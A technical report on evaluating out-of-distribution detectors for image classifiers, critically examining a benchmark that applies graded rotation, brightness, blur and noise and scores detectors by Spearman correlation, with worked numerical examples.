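# Measuring out-of-distribution detectors with graded rotation, brightness, blur and noise

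## What is out-of-distribution detection, and why is the size of a shift hard to state?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID), and those that don't are called out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector gives each input a score and uses it to classify the input as ID or OOD. Detection is useful because models tend to fail without warning. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) describe a medical diagnosis model that keeps classifying with high confidence when it should pass a difficult case to a human. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the field's name.

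Researchers mostly test a detector by feeding it images from a second, unrelated dataset and measuring how well its scores separate the two datasets. In *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification* (2023), Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues at the French research institute CEA List and the company Thales UK argue that this test gives no independent measure of how far apart the datasets are. They propose altering the images of a single dataset in growing steps, by rotating them, changing their brightness, or adding blur or noise, and checking whether the detector's average confidence changes with the size of the alteration.

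### From an image to a confidence score

Take a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, among them airplane, bird and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. For any image the network computes ten numbers, one per class. These are the logits. A logit can be any real number, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$ into values that look like probabilities:

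$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_N}}$$

With three classes instead of ten, logits of 4, 1 and 0 become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

These values are positive and sum to one for any image. The network has no eleventh output for "none of these". Given a photograph of a house number or a square of television static, it still produces ten logits and assigns the image to the class with the largest one.

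A classifier can also give a high probability to the class it predicts for an out-of-distribution input. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 14, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, and information in their overall level is lost. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a lead of three makes one class about twenty times as probable as another. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted class was 91%.

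The top softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence when taken at face value. It works better for ranking inputs, because it tends to be somewhat lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, even when both are high. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used it as a baseline detector, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). *Igeood* (2022) gives the full rule, which accepts an image as ID if its largest softmax probability exceeds a chosen threshold and rejects it as OOD otherwise.

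Many later detectors still compare a confidence score with a threshold and change only how the score is computed. Some use the largest logit and skip the softmax. Others use the features, the vector of numbers that the network computes just before the logits, and measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Papers differ on whether a higher score means that an image is more or less like the training data. In this report, a higher confidence score always means "more like the training data".

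### Two ways for images to differ

A covariate shift changes how images look but not their correct labels, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred. In the notation of *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given an input, stays the same. A semantic shift changes what the images show, as when an animal classifier receives a picture of a car. The two shifts often occur together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a classifier for ImageNet, a large dataset with a thousand object classes, that receives images from the scene dataset Places.

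OOD is used here in its literal sense, "from a different distribution", which covers both kinds. Much of the field uses the term more narrowly. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), mainstream work aims to detect semantic shift, and a smaller body of work also tries to reject covariate shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because a classifier should still recognise it. The boundary is unclear even in textbooks. For a classifier of cats and dogs, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) counts dog breeds missing from the training set as OOD, though the label "dog" still fits them.

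Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the training set. Noise and blur are a shift for a model trained only on clean photographs, but probably not for one trained on data from the open web, since Li and colleagues easily found similarly degraded images in LAION-400M, a large web-scraped dataset.

### Testing with a second dataset

The usual test is cross-dataset evaluation. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the OOD data might be SVHN, a set of house-number images. The tester runs the detector on CIFAR-10 test images and on SVHN images, then measures how well the confidence scores separate the two datasets.

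Suppose the detector gives five CIFAR-10 images the scores 0.99, 0.97, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60, and four SVHN images the scores 0.95, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. (These scores are invented, and real tests use thousands of images.) The first common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random ID image gets a higher score than a random OOD image. There are twenty ways to pair a CIFAR-10 image with an SVHN image. The top two CIFAR-10 images score higher than all four SVHN images, the next two score higher than three, and the last scores higher than two. The CIFAR-10 image therefore has the higher score in sixteen of the twenty pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80, usually printed in papers as 80. A detector that assigned scores at random would average 50.

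The second measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold is low enough to accept 95% of ID images. With only five ID images, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it is 0.60. Two of the four SVHN images also pass this threshold, so FPR95 is 50%.

The choice of positive class changes FPR95 but not AUROC. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, treat ID images as positive, as above, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive. Under the second convention, a threshold strict enough to catch all four SVHN images would wrongly reject three of the five CIFAR-10 images, so FPR95 becomes 60%.

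The ranking of scores matters more than their raw values, as results from Hendrycks and Gimpel show. They tested a digit classifier on notMNIST, a set of letters in various typefaces. MSP separated the letters from digits with an AUROC of 85, even though the classifier's mean top probability on the letters was 92%. Read as confidence, that 92% would suggest that the classifier could not distinguish letters from digits.

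### Why separation is not distance

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. If the four SVHN scores were 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, AUROC would rise to 100, its maximum, and it would still be 100 if they were 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. A very slight difference between datasets can also produce a perfect score if it is consistent, because a detector needs only some feature that one dataset has and the other lacks. For example, Zhang and colleagues left out two OOD sets from earlier work, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because their images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial.

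A second difficulty is that an AUROC depends on the detector as well as on the pair of datasets. One detector may score 95 on a pair and another 70, though the datasets are the same. Xu-Darme and colleagues argue that it is hard to quantify the margin between two datasets independently of the method under test, and so hard to establish any reference scale for it.

Formal definitions do not provide a scale either. Zhang and colleagues give one of the few explicit definitions, in which a distribution is OOD with respect to a reference if, roughly, nearly all of its probability mass lies in regions where the reference has essentially none. We can use this definition to decide whether cars are OOD for a classifier of animals, but it is a yes-or-no criterion, so it cannot rank two OOD datasets.

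### Near and far

Instead of a scale, researchers most often use two labels, near-OOD and far-OOD. Yang and colleagues sorted OOD datasets into near-OOD, which differ from the ID data only by semantic shift, and far-OOD, which also have an obvious covariate shift. When CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) is the ID dataset, the near group consists of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, minus 2,502 images whose classes overlap with CIFAR-100. The far group contains handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues treat "hard" and "easy" as equivalent names for near and far.

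One would therefore expect every detector to do better on the far group. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) even offers a reason, which is that existing detectors lean heavily on covariate shift, and far datasets have plenty of it. On CIFAR-10 the expectation holds for thirteen of the fourteen methods that Xu-Darme and colleagues compare. On CIFAR-100 it fails for most of them. Five of the fourteen, with AUROC averaged over each group:

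| Detector | Source of the confidence score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | largest softmax probability | 80.1 | 77.6 |
| MaxLogit | largest logit | 81.0 | 78.6 |
| KNN | distance to the k-th nearest training image, in feature space | 79.9 | 82.2 |
| ViM | logits, plus how far the features stray from the main directions of the training features | 74.9 | 82.4 |
| MDS | distance to the nearest class average in feature space, adjusted for spread | 51.4 | 70.1 |

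"Most" here is a narrow majority, since eight of the fourteen methods score higher on the near group and six on the far group. One of the eight is CODE, the authors' own detector, in the version that looks for four visual patterns per class. The version with six patterns scores 73.0 near and 76.4 far, so counting it instead would split the methods seven to seven. No method scores more than 3.3 points higher on the near group, while MDS scores almost nineteen points higher on the far group.

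Most of these figures also come from single runs, because Xu-Darme and colleagues took twelve of the fourteen rows from Yang and colleagues, who ran each method once. Zhang and colleagues later repeated the comparison over three training runs, with SVHN in place of the clothing pictures. MSP again did better on the near group than on the far group, 80.27 against 77.76. Its scores varied by less than half a point between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. ViM again did better on the far group, 81.70 against 74.98. DICE, a method that prunes the network's last layer before scoring, did better on the opposite group from before.

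So the reversal is real for some detectors, small, and absent for others. What it establishes is fairly specific. MSP and ViM started from the same classifier and the same images, and they disagree about which group is easier to tell from CIFAR-100. If ease of detection were a measure of distance, the two groups would have two different orders at once. (A group average can also hide one awkward dataset, which is a further reason not to read it as a distance.)

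The meaning of "near" has also changed. ImageNet has a thousand diverse classes, so Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which datasets were semantically near to it. They grouped datasets by how well detectors had performed on them instead, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this grouping. It is a sensible way to build an easy test and a hard one, but "near" then means "hard to detect", so explaining a detector's low score by the nearness of the data would be circular.

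Papers disagree about whether some datasets are near or far. The 2022 benchmark left the wildlife photographs of iNaturalist and the general photographs of OpenImage-O out of its far group for ImageNet, while version 1.5 includes both. However, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) calls OpenImage-O near, and *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls iNaturalist near. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* bases near and far on distance in feature space, a third meaning in addition to the kind of shift and the difficulty of detection.

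In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) replace the labels with a more principled calculation. They pass every dataset through CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared feature space, compute four measures of proximity to the ID data, and use a clustering algorithm to form near, mid and far groups. SVHN comes out as mid for the CIFAR datasets and far for Tiny ImageNet, a distinction that a fixed label would miss. Three versions of CLIP largely agree on the order of the datasets on three of the four measures. This method is an improvement because the grouping no longer depends on the detectors under test. However, the distances still come from a neural network, and nobody knows beforehand what they should be.

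### Grading the damage to an image

When an experimenter creates the shift, its strength is at least a known setting. Robustness research had worked this way for years. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying fifteen kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and changes of brightness, to ImageNet's validation images. Each kind has five severity levels, which gives 75 altered versions. CIFAR-10-C is the counterpart for CIFAR-10. Both were built to measure how often classifiers predict the wrong class, without using a detector or confidence score. The severity levels are not a common unit of distance across kinds of damage. Fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors on each kind of damage by those of an older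 network, AlexNet, before averaging. At the highest severity the object may vanish, so *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5. Xu-Darme and colleagues applied graded damage to detectors, tracking the confidence score instead of counting wrong labels.

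## How does the benchmark work, and what does its statistic capture?

Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues presented the first version of the benchmark in *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (2023). Xu-Darme and colleagues applied it to fourteen detectors in their second paper, published in the proceedings of the SAFECOMP 2023 workshops on computer safety. Both papers use the same procedure, and the first gives the settings in more detail.

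### From a test set to one correlation

The tester needs a trained classifier, a detector that gives each input a confidence score, and the test set that goes with the classifier's training data. Suppose the dataset is CIFAR-10 and the perturbation is noise. The tester adds a little noise to all 10,000 test images, passes them through the classifier and the detector, and averages the confidence scores. Then the tester goes back to the clean images, adds more noise, and averages again. Eight noise levels, including zero, give eight averages. The perturbed images are not used in training, and the procedure does not use the correct labels.

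Write $P_\alpha$ for a perturbation of magnitude $\alpha$, $f$ for the classifier and $C$ for the detector's confidence score. The quantity of interest at each level is the expected confidence,

$$E(P_\alpha, C) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{id}}\left[\,C\big(P_\alpha(x),\, f(P_\alpha(x))\big)\right]$$

where the expectation runs over images $x$ from the ID distribution $\mathcal{D}_{id}$. Xu-Darme and colleagues estimate it by averaging over the test set.

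The score has two arguments, the perturbed image and the class that the classifier predicts for it, because some detectors use both. Others ignore the class. If blur changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat", a detector that keeps separate statistics for each class will start comparing the image with cats. Its average score can therefore change because the images look stranger or because the predictions have changed, and the average alone doesn't show which.

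The last step compares two orderings. The tester ranks the $n$ magnitudes from smallest to largest, ranks the $n$ averages in the same way, and computes the Spearman correlation:

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks at level $i$. This short form is valid only when no two values are equal. If average confidence rises at every step, all the differences are zero and $r_s$ is 1, while a fall at every step gives −1. The tester then compares $r_s$ with the expected sign, the direction confidence should move.

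### The five scales

There are four kinds of perturbation, but rotation has two scales, which makes five. These are the levels in the first paper:

| Perturbation | What the setting controls | Levels | Expected sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | standard deviation of a Gaussian blur with a 3 by 3 kernel | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 2.0, 5.0, 10.0 | − |
| Noise | ratio of Gaussian noise to the image's range | 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, then 0.7 and 1.0 | − |
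| Brightness | share of the original kept when blending with black | 0.1 and 0.3, then 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 | + |
| Rotation forth | angle in degrees | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70, 90, 110, 130, 150, 180 | − |
| Rotation back | angle in degrees | 180, 210, 240, 270, 300, 320, 340, 350, 360 | + |

The second paper covers the same ranges but gives only their end points. Its summary score for a detector is the mean of fifteen correlations (five scales on each of three datasets), after reversing the sign of those that should be negative. Two of the five scales use rotation, so rotation accounts for two fifths of the score.

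A minus sign means that confidence should fall as the setting increases. Brightness and rotation back have a plus sign because their scales run from altered images to the unaltered image, which is at a brightness of 1.0 and a rotation of 360 degrees.

The circle has to be split in two because a full turn brings a picture back to its starting point. Xu-Darme and colleagues expected average confidence to fall until 180 degrees and then rise again, forming a V. A symmetrical V has a Spearman correlation of zero, so a detector that behaved exactly as they hoped would have scored zero over the full circle. On each half, the ideal curve moves in only one direction.

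The noise setting adapts to each image. For an image $x$ and ratio $\lambda$, the standard deviation of the noise is

$$\sigma(x) = \lambda \times (\max(x) - \min(x))$$

The benchmark scales noise to each image's range of pixel values. At a ratio of 0.1, an image whose values run from 0 to 1 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a foggy, low-contrast image whose values run from 0.4 to 0.6 gets noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02. This keeps noise from obscuring faint images at lower ratios than others. At a ratio of 1.0, the standard deviation equals the image's whole range.

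The benchmark changes brightness by blending each image with black, which multiplies every pixel by the setting. At 0.1, each pixel keeps a tenth of its value. The benchmark only darkens images, so it includes no overexposed ones.

Blur is the least regular of the scales, and its nine settings yield only about six clearly different amounts of blur. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, and the standard deviation controls how quickly the weights decline with distance. A 3 by 3 kernel includes only the pixel and the eight around it, so even a very large standard deviation can't blur the image more than a plain average of nine pixels would. By the Gaussian formula, the centre pixel has a weight of 0.62 when the standard deviation is 0.5, 0.20 when it is 1, 0.13 when it is 2 and 0.112 when it is 10, compared with 0.111 in a plain average. The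 last three levels therefore produce very similar images, though the standard deviation grows fivefold between them. At the other end of the scale, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the neighbours a weight of about $10^{-22}$, which leaves the image practically unchanged.

The strongest blur is mild on a large image. For the first paper, Xu-Darme and colleagues resized their photographs of birds and cars to 448 by 448 pixels. At that size, averaging over a three-pixel square removes only the finest detail, but it blurs a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, much more. They write that they set each maximum where the result looked dissimilar to the original. They judged this by eye, and the judgement seems generous for blur on large photographs. They also acknowledge that no single magnitude makes a dataset OOD in every case, so no point on the scales marks where ID ends and OOD begins.

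### What the expected signs assume

The signs in the table depend on the assumption that a larger perturbation puts the altered dataset further from the original. Xu-Darme and colleagues first hypothesized that the intensity of a perturbation can serve as a ground-truth measure of the discrepancy between the two datasets. In the second paper, they assume only that the discrepancy correlates with the perturbation's magnitude.

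The statistic is a rank correlation, so it uses the order of the magnitudes and ignores the gaps between them. A blur of 10 needn't be twice as far from the training data as a blur of 5. Each scale also gets its own correlation, so a noise ratio of 1.0 needn't match any particular angle of rotation. But each increase in magnitude has to move the images further from the training data. If photographs turned by 180 degrees were closer to the training data than photographs turned by 90, a detector that responded correctly would score lower, and the benchmark couldn't distinguish it from a faulty one. Xu-Darme and colleagues say they measure a detector's consistency, which is a suitably modest term because a detector can be consistent with the magnitude setting whether or not the setting measures distance.

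### Why use ranks?

Xu-Darme and colleagues decided against running the usual separation test between clean and perturbed images at each level, because small perturbations leave the two distributions of scores almost identical. At a rotation of ten degrees, for example, the AUROC might be barely above 50 for every detector tested.

They also considered the average slope of the confidence curve and rejected it for two reasons. First, averaging slopes can hide the absence of a consistent trend. Suppose one detector's average confidence at five evenly spaced levels falls from 0.90 to 0.70 and 0.60, then rises to 0.72 and 0.80, while another's falls steadily through 0.90, 0.875, 0.85, 0.825 and 0.80. Both have an average change of −0.025 per step, because the calculation depends only on the first and last values.

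Xu-Darme and colleagues' other reason for using the Spearman correlation is that a steeper curve isn't necessarily a better one. Detectors' confidence scores are on different scales. MSP lies between 0 and 1, while the largest logit has no upper limit and may fall by several units under the same perturbation. Multiplying a detector's scores by ten makes its slope ten times as steep, but the detector still accepts and rejects the same images if its threshold is also multiplied by ten. The Spearman correlation removes this difference in scale because it uses only ranks, which they call its key advantage.

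*ODP-Bench* (2025), which tests methods for predicting a model's accuracy on OOD data, also chose Spearman correlation over $R^2$, for similar reasons. $R^2$ is the share of variation that a straight line explains. The paper gives one example where a few outliers make $R^2$ high although the ranks agree poorly, and another where $R^2$ is high although the predictions run in the wrong direction. The second problem would be serious here, because a detector whose confidence rose linearly with noise, when it should fall, would get a perfect $R^2$.

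The benchmark averages scores before ranking them, so a nonlinear change to a detector's scoring scale can change its Spearman correlation, even if the change preserves the order of the scores. Multiplying the scores by a positive constant or adding a constant has no effect. For example, if two images score 0.9 and 0.1 at one level and 0.4 each at the next, their average falls from 0.50 to 0.40. If the detector instead reports the base-10 logarithm of each score, the average rises from −0.52 to −0.40. The Spearman correlation across these two levels is −1 for the original scores and 1 for their logarithms. Yet both versions of the detector would have the same AUROC and could make identical decisions about every image, because taking logarithms preserves the order of the scores.

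### Five levels worked by hand

With five levels, the rank formula reduces to $r_s = 1 - \sum d_i^2 / 20$. For example, the averages might be 0.90, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25, in order of increasing magnitude. The magnitudes have ranks 1 to 5, and the averages, ranked from lowest to highest, have ranks 5, 4, 3, 1 and 2. The rank differences $d_i$ are −4, −2, 0, 3 and 3. Their squares add up to 38, so $r_s = 1 - 38/20 = -0.90$.

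The table gives this curve and three others, all invented. The last column is Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between orderings.

| Shape of the curve | Average confidence at levels 1 to 5 | Spearman | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny steady fall | 0.900, 0.899, 0.898, 0.897, 0.896 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Steep fall, small late rise | 0.90, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 | −0.90 | −0.80 |
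| Steep fall, almost full recovery | 0.90, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| U-shape | 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.72, 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

The first detector gets a perfect score of −1.00, although its confidence falls by only 0.004 in total. In most applications such a small change would be useless, because clean images differ from one another by far more. The second detector's confidence falls by 0.70 before rising slightly, and it gets a worse score of −0.90. Xu-Darme and colleagues would accept this outcome in principle, because they set out to reward consistency and not sensitivity. But a reader who assumed that the better score meant a better detector would be wrong about which of the two could catch a badly damaged image.

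The third curve is more troubling because this detector gives the most heavily perturbed images an average of 0.89, almost the same as clean ones. In their second paper, Xu-Darme and colleagues flag a correlation in red if it has the wrong sign or an absolute value below 0.3, and print it in bold if it has the expected sign and an absolute value above 0.9. A value of −0.40 would get neither mark. So a detector could fail completely at the strongest level, where one would most want it to work, without being flagged in red.

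The correlation for the U-shape is close to zero, even though confidence and magnitude may be closely related. Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, notes that Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are poor at detecting relationships that change direction, even when the data contain no noise. A flat, erratic curve and a smooth non-monotonic response can therefore both score near zero, though they need different explanations.

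The choice of levels can also affect the result, because closely spaced levels in one part of the range give that part more influence. Six of the eight noise levels in the first paper are at or below a ratio of 0.5. For example, a detector's average confidence might fall linearly from 0.90 without noise to 0.40 at a ratio of 0.5, then rise linearly to 0.85 at 1.0. Its Spearman correlation would be −0.43 at the eight printed levels but −0.26 at six evenly spaced levels (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0), and only the second result would be flagged. There is no neutral spacing to use instead, because nobody knows how the magnitude setting translates into distance.

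### How much can a few levels show?

Five averages can fall in 120 different orders. One order gives a correlation of −1 and another gives 1, so if the order were random, a perfect correlation in either direction would occur 1.7% of the time. Eight more orders give −0.90 or 0.90, which raises the chance of a correlation at least that strong to 8.3%. With five levels, therefore, only a perfect correlation passes the conventional 5% test of significance. The threshold falls to roughly 0.74 with eight levels, 0.70 with nine and 0.59 with twelve. Xu-Darme and colleagues flag results as weak only below 0.3, which is well under all of these thresholds.

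Standard software can give too low a p-value for a Spearman correlation in a small sample. The documentation of SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, says that the usual p-value is accurate only above about 500 observations and recommends a permutation test for smaller samples. The test computes the correlation for every possible pairing of the values, or for a large random sample of pairings. In one of SciPy's examples, five points with one tie have a correlation of 0.82. The usual p-value is 0.089, while a permutation test using all 120 pairings gives 0.13.

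Neither figure deserves much weight, though, because a random order is not a realistic alternative. Each level contains the same images as the last, altered slightly more, so the levels aren't independent and their averages tend to follow a smooth curve even when the detector is bad. The averages are also precise. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 across images, the average of 10,000 scores has a standard error of 0.0003. Repeating the test with new images from the same source would probably reproduce the tiny, steady fall in the table, but statistical significance of this sort wouldn't make the fall any more useful.

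*Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) uses a method that would help estimate how much the benchmark's correlation would change with a different sample of images. It applies three levels of degradation to each source image, then estimates uncertainty by resampling the source images with replacement 5,000 times, keeping the three degraded versions of each image together. For the benchmark, this would mean resampling the test set, recomputing the average at every level, and recording the new correlation each time. The spread of those correlations would show which reversals in a curve are reliable and which depend on a few images.

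Even so, resampling images would miss the variation from training, which is larger. For the first paper, Xu-Darme and colleagues trained their own detectors three times from different random starting points. For one version, on blurred photographs of cars, the correlation averaged −0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.60, so a single run could have made that detector look either good or bad. The two papers give no estimate of this variation for most of their correlations.

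### Ties and near-ties

When two averages are equal, both usually get the mean of the ranks they would have occupied. The short formula is then slightly off, and the correct value is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks. In SciPy's five-point example, the short formula gives 0.825 and the correct calculation gives 0.821.

Ties can penalise a detector for reacting quickly. Suppose a detector's average confidence is 0.90, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 over the five levels, because it reaches the bottom of its scale by the third. Its correlation is −0.89, which is weaker than the −1.00 of the detector whose confidence fell by only 0.004 in total. One could reasonably argue that the quicker detector did everything a user would want, since it firmly rejected the perturbed images and its score could not fall any further.

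If the average is the same at every level, there is no order to compare, so the correlation is undefined and SciPy returns "not a number". *Strength Is Not Value* (2026), a study of methods for finding errors in data tables, leaves such runs out of its totals instead of counting them as zero. That would be wrong for a detector benchmark, because a detector that doesn't react to a perturbation has failed the test, and excluding the result could raise its overall average.

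Exact ties should be rare among averages of thousands of scores, but the blur scale makes one more likely because its first two levels, 0.0 and 0.1, produce effectively the same image. The first paper's results suggest that a tie occurred. With nine different averages, the correlation can only take values one sixtieth apart, and the values nearest to −0.86 round to −0.85 and −0.87. The paper nevertheless reports a blur correlation of −0.86 for MSP on photographs of birds. A single tie makes that figure possible, probably between the two weakest settings. The effect is small, since one tie changes a perfect −1 to −0.996, and if rounding error puts the two levels in the wrong order the result is −0.98. The strong end of the scale is a bigger concern, because three of the nine levels produce nearly identical images and differences of no practical importance can decide their order.

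### What an average hides

An average can fall while most of the scores rise. For example, two detectors might both give ten clean images a score of 0.90. After a perturbation, the first gives all ten a score of 0.80, while the second gives eight of them 0.95 and the other two 0.20. The average is 0.80 in both cases, so the benchmark rates the detectors equally. But the first has an AUROC of 100, because it ranks every perturbed image below every clean one. The second ranks eight of the ten perturbed images above the clean ones, so its AUROC is only 20, far below the 50 expected from guessing.

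This is more likely when scores have no fixed limits. A detector based on distances in feature space can assign enormous distances to a handful of images, which then dominate the average. The median would be more robust, and the change to logarithms described above would not affect which score it picks out, at least with an odd number of images, where the median is the middle score. But it would still not capture the scores of the images on either side of it.

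A dataset of driving videos shows how much averaging can hide. In *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) applied twelve kinds of degradation to ten clips at five severity levels. A baseline network then predicted a "sensor health" value for each clip, which should fall as the damage gets worse. For each kind of degradation, Aher reports the Spearman correlation between predicted and true health over fifty individual clips, and a yes-or-no check that the predictions never rise from one severity level to the next. A good correlation is positive here because predicted and true health should fall together.

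For rain, the predictions pass the check. Five averages in that order would have a perfect correlation, barring ties, but the correlation over the fifty clips is only 0.65. This is probably because the clips show different roads at different times of day, and the network's prediction depends on the scene as well as the rain. The 0.65 figure is more relevant for a user who has to judge one clip at a time.

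The low-light results show why the check is useful alongside the correlation. The average prediction rises from 0.426 at severity 1 to 0.460 at severity 3, then falls to 0.171 at severity 5. The correlation is still 0.56, not much lower than for rain, so without the check the low-light result would look only slightly less successful than the rain result.

The perturbation benchmark could easily adopt both practices. It already produces a score for every image at every level, so a tester could compute a separate correlation for each image and report how many have the expected sign. This would require no further runs of the classifier, which account for most of the computation. It would also remove differences between scenes from the comparison, because it would compare each image only with altered versions of itself.

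### Would another statistic do better?

Kendall's tau compares every pair of levels, and five levels make ten pairs. It is the number of pairs where the level with the larger magnitude has the higher average confidence, minus the number where it has the lower, divided by the total number of pairs (again assuming no ties). For the steep fall with a small late rise, confidence rises in one pair and falls in nine, so tau is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.80.

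A tau of −0.80 is easier to interpret than Spearman's −0.90 because it means that 90% of the pairs are in the expected order, while a Spearman value has no such direct reading. The two statistics otherwise have much the same weaknesses. Both depend only on order, so both give the fall of 0.004 a perfect score. Both are at or near zero for the U-shape, and neither uses individual images once the averages are computed.

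Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, where they designed a graded test for language models. The test corrupts the examples in a prompt by increasing amounts and checks whether the model's uncertainty rises too. They compared six measures, including Spearman, Pearson and two versions of Kendall's tau, on simulated data with a known underlying correlation, and found that Spearman estimated it most accurately and with the least variation.

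The comparison by Chung and colleagues gives only limited support for using Spearman's coefficient here. Every curve in their simulation, such as the exponentials and cubes, only rose or only fell, so it didn't test how the measures handle a reversal. Part of Spearman's advantage also comes from its scale. For two normally distributed quantities with a correlation of 0.5, Kendall's tau is 0.33 by definition and Spearman's coefficient is 0.48, but being further from 0.5 doesn't make tau a worse guide to order. Chung and colleagues also wanted to correlate many individual measurements with a few levels, whereas Xu-Darme and colleagues first reduce each level to a single average.

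Chatterjee's own coefficient does respond to curves that change direction. In large samples, it approaches 1 whenever one quantity is a function of the other, whatever the function's shape. That is too permissive for this benchmark, which tests the direction of the change, because confidence that rose steadily with noise would score as well as confidence that fell.

Unlike Spearman correlation, AUROC at each level measures how often a clean image scores higher than a perturbed one. In the example where scores fall slightly but steadily, suppose that the scores at each level follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. AUROC would then be 50 at the first level, which has no perturbation, and only about 54 at the last, so the detector barely separates clean images from perturbed ones despite its perfect Spearman correlation. AUROC also stays the same if a detector reports the logarithms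 of its scores, and it would distinguish between the two detectors in the ten-image example.

Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, make a similar level-by-level comparison, though with a different goal. They follow an image's features through a network's layers and summarise the path in two numbers, its relative length and how much it turns. They plot the distributions of these numbers for clean images beside those for corrupted images at each of five severity levels. The clean and corrupted distributions move further apart as severity increases. Such plots show how much the distributions overlap, which a single correlation can't do.

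Xu-Darme and colleagues object that small perturbations are barely separable, which is correct but not decisive. An AUROC of 51 at ten degrees of rotation accurately describes a detector that hardly reacts to that much rotation. It is a problem only for ranking detectors at that level alone. AUROC is also limited at the other end because it can't go above 100. A detector could reach 100 at a noise ratio of 0.3 and then become steadily more confident as the ratio rose to 1.0, and its AUROC would stay at 100 as long as its scores stayed below those of clean images. The Spearman correlation would pick up that reversal.

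AUROC, which measures how far the scores have separated at each level, is therefore best used together with a rank correlation, which shows whether the averages keep moving in one direction. Neither replaces a plot of the curve. With eight to twelve points per scale, the plot is small enough to print, and Xu-Darme and colleagues include several, which make the oddest results in their tables understandable.

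## Which detectors tracked the size of the perturbation?

No detector tracked every perturbation closely on every dataset. In the two 2023 papers, most detectors' confidence scores fell as images became blurrier or darker. The detectors differed much more in their response to noise. As the noise grew, some detectors' scores fell at every step, while others' rose.

For the first paper, Xu-Darme and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a widely used fifty-layer image classifier, on each of three datasets: Caltech-101 (9,144 images of varied objects), CUB-200 (11,788 photographs of 200 bird species) and Stanford Cars (16,185 photographs of 196 car models). They also trained a VGG19, an older design, on CUB-200. The second paper covers fourteen detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For this paper, they used pretrained classifiers from Yang and colleagues' OpenOOD benchmark, which uses an eighteen-layer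 ResNet for both CIFAR datasets and a ResNet50 for ImageNet.

### What the detectors compute

MSP uses only the largest softmax probability and MaxLogit only the largest logit, but the energy score combines all the logits:

$$C_{\text{energy}} = \log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_N}\right)$$

Adding 10 to each of the logits 4, 1 and 0 raises their energy score from 4.07 to 14.07 but leaves MSP at 0.936. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), the top probability is 1.00 for an ID image and 0.99 for an image of a house number, but their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11, with the sign set so that higher means more confident.

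ReAct computes the energy after capping unusually large feature values, and DICE computes it after pruning the last layer. ODIN rescales the logits and alters the image very slightly before taking the top probability. KLM compares the softmax output with the average output for each class, and GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients.

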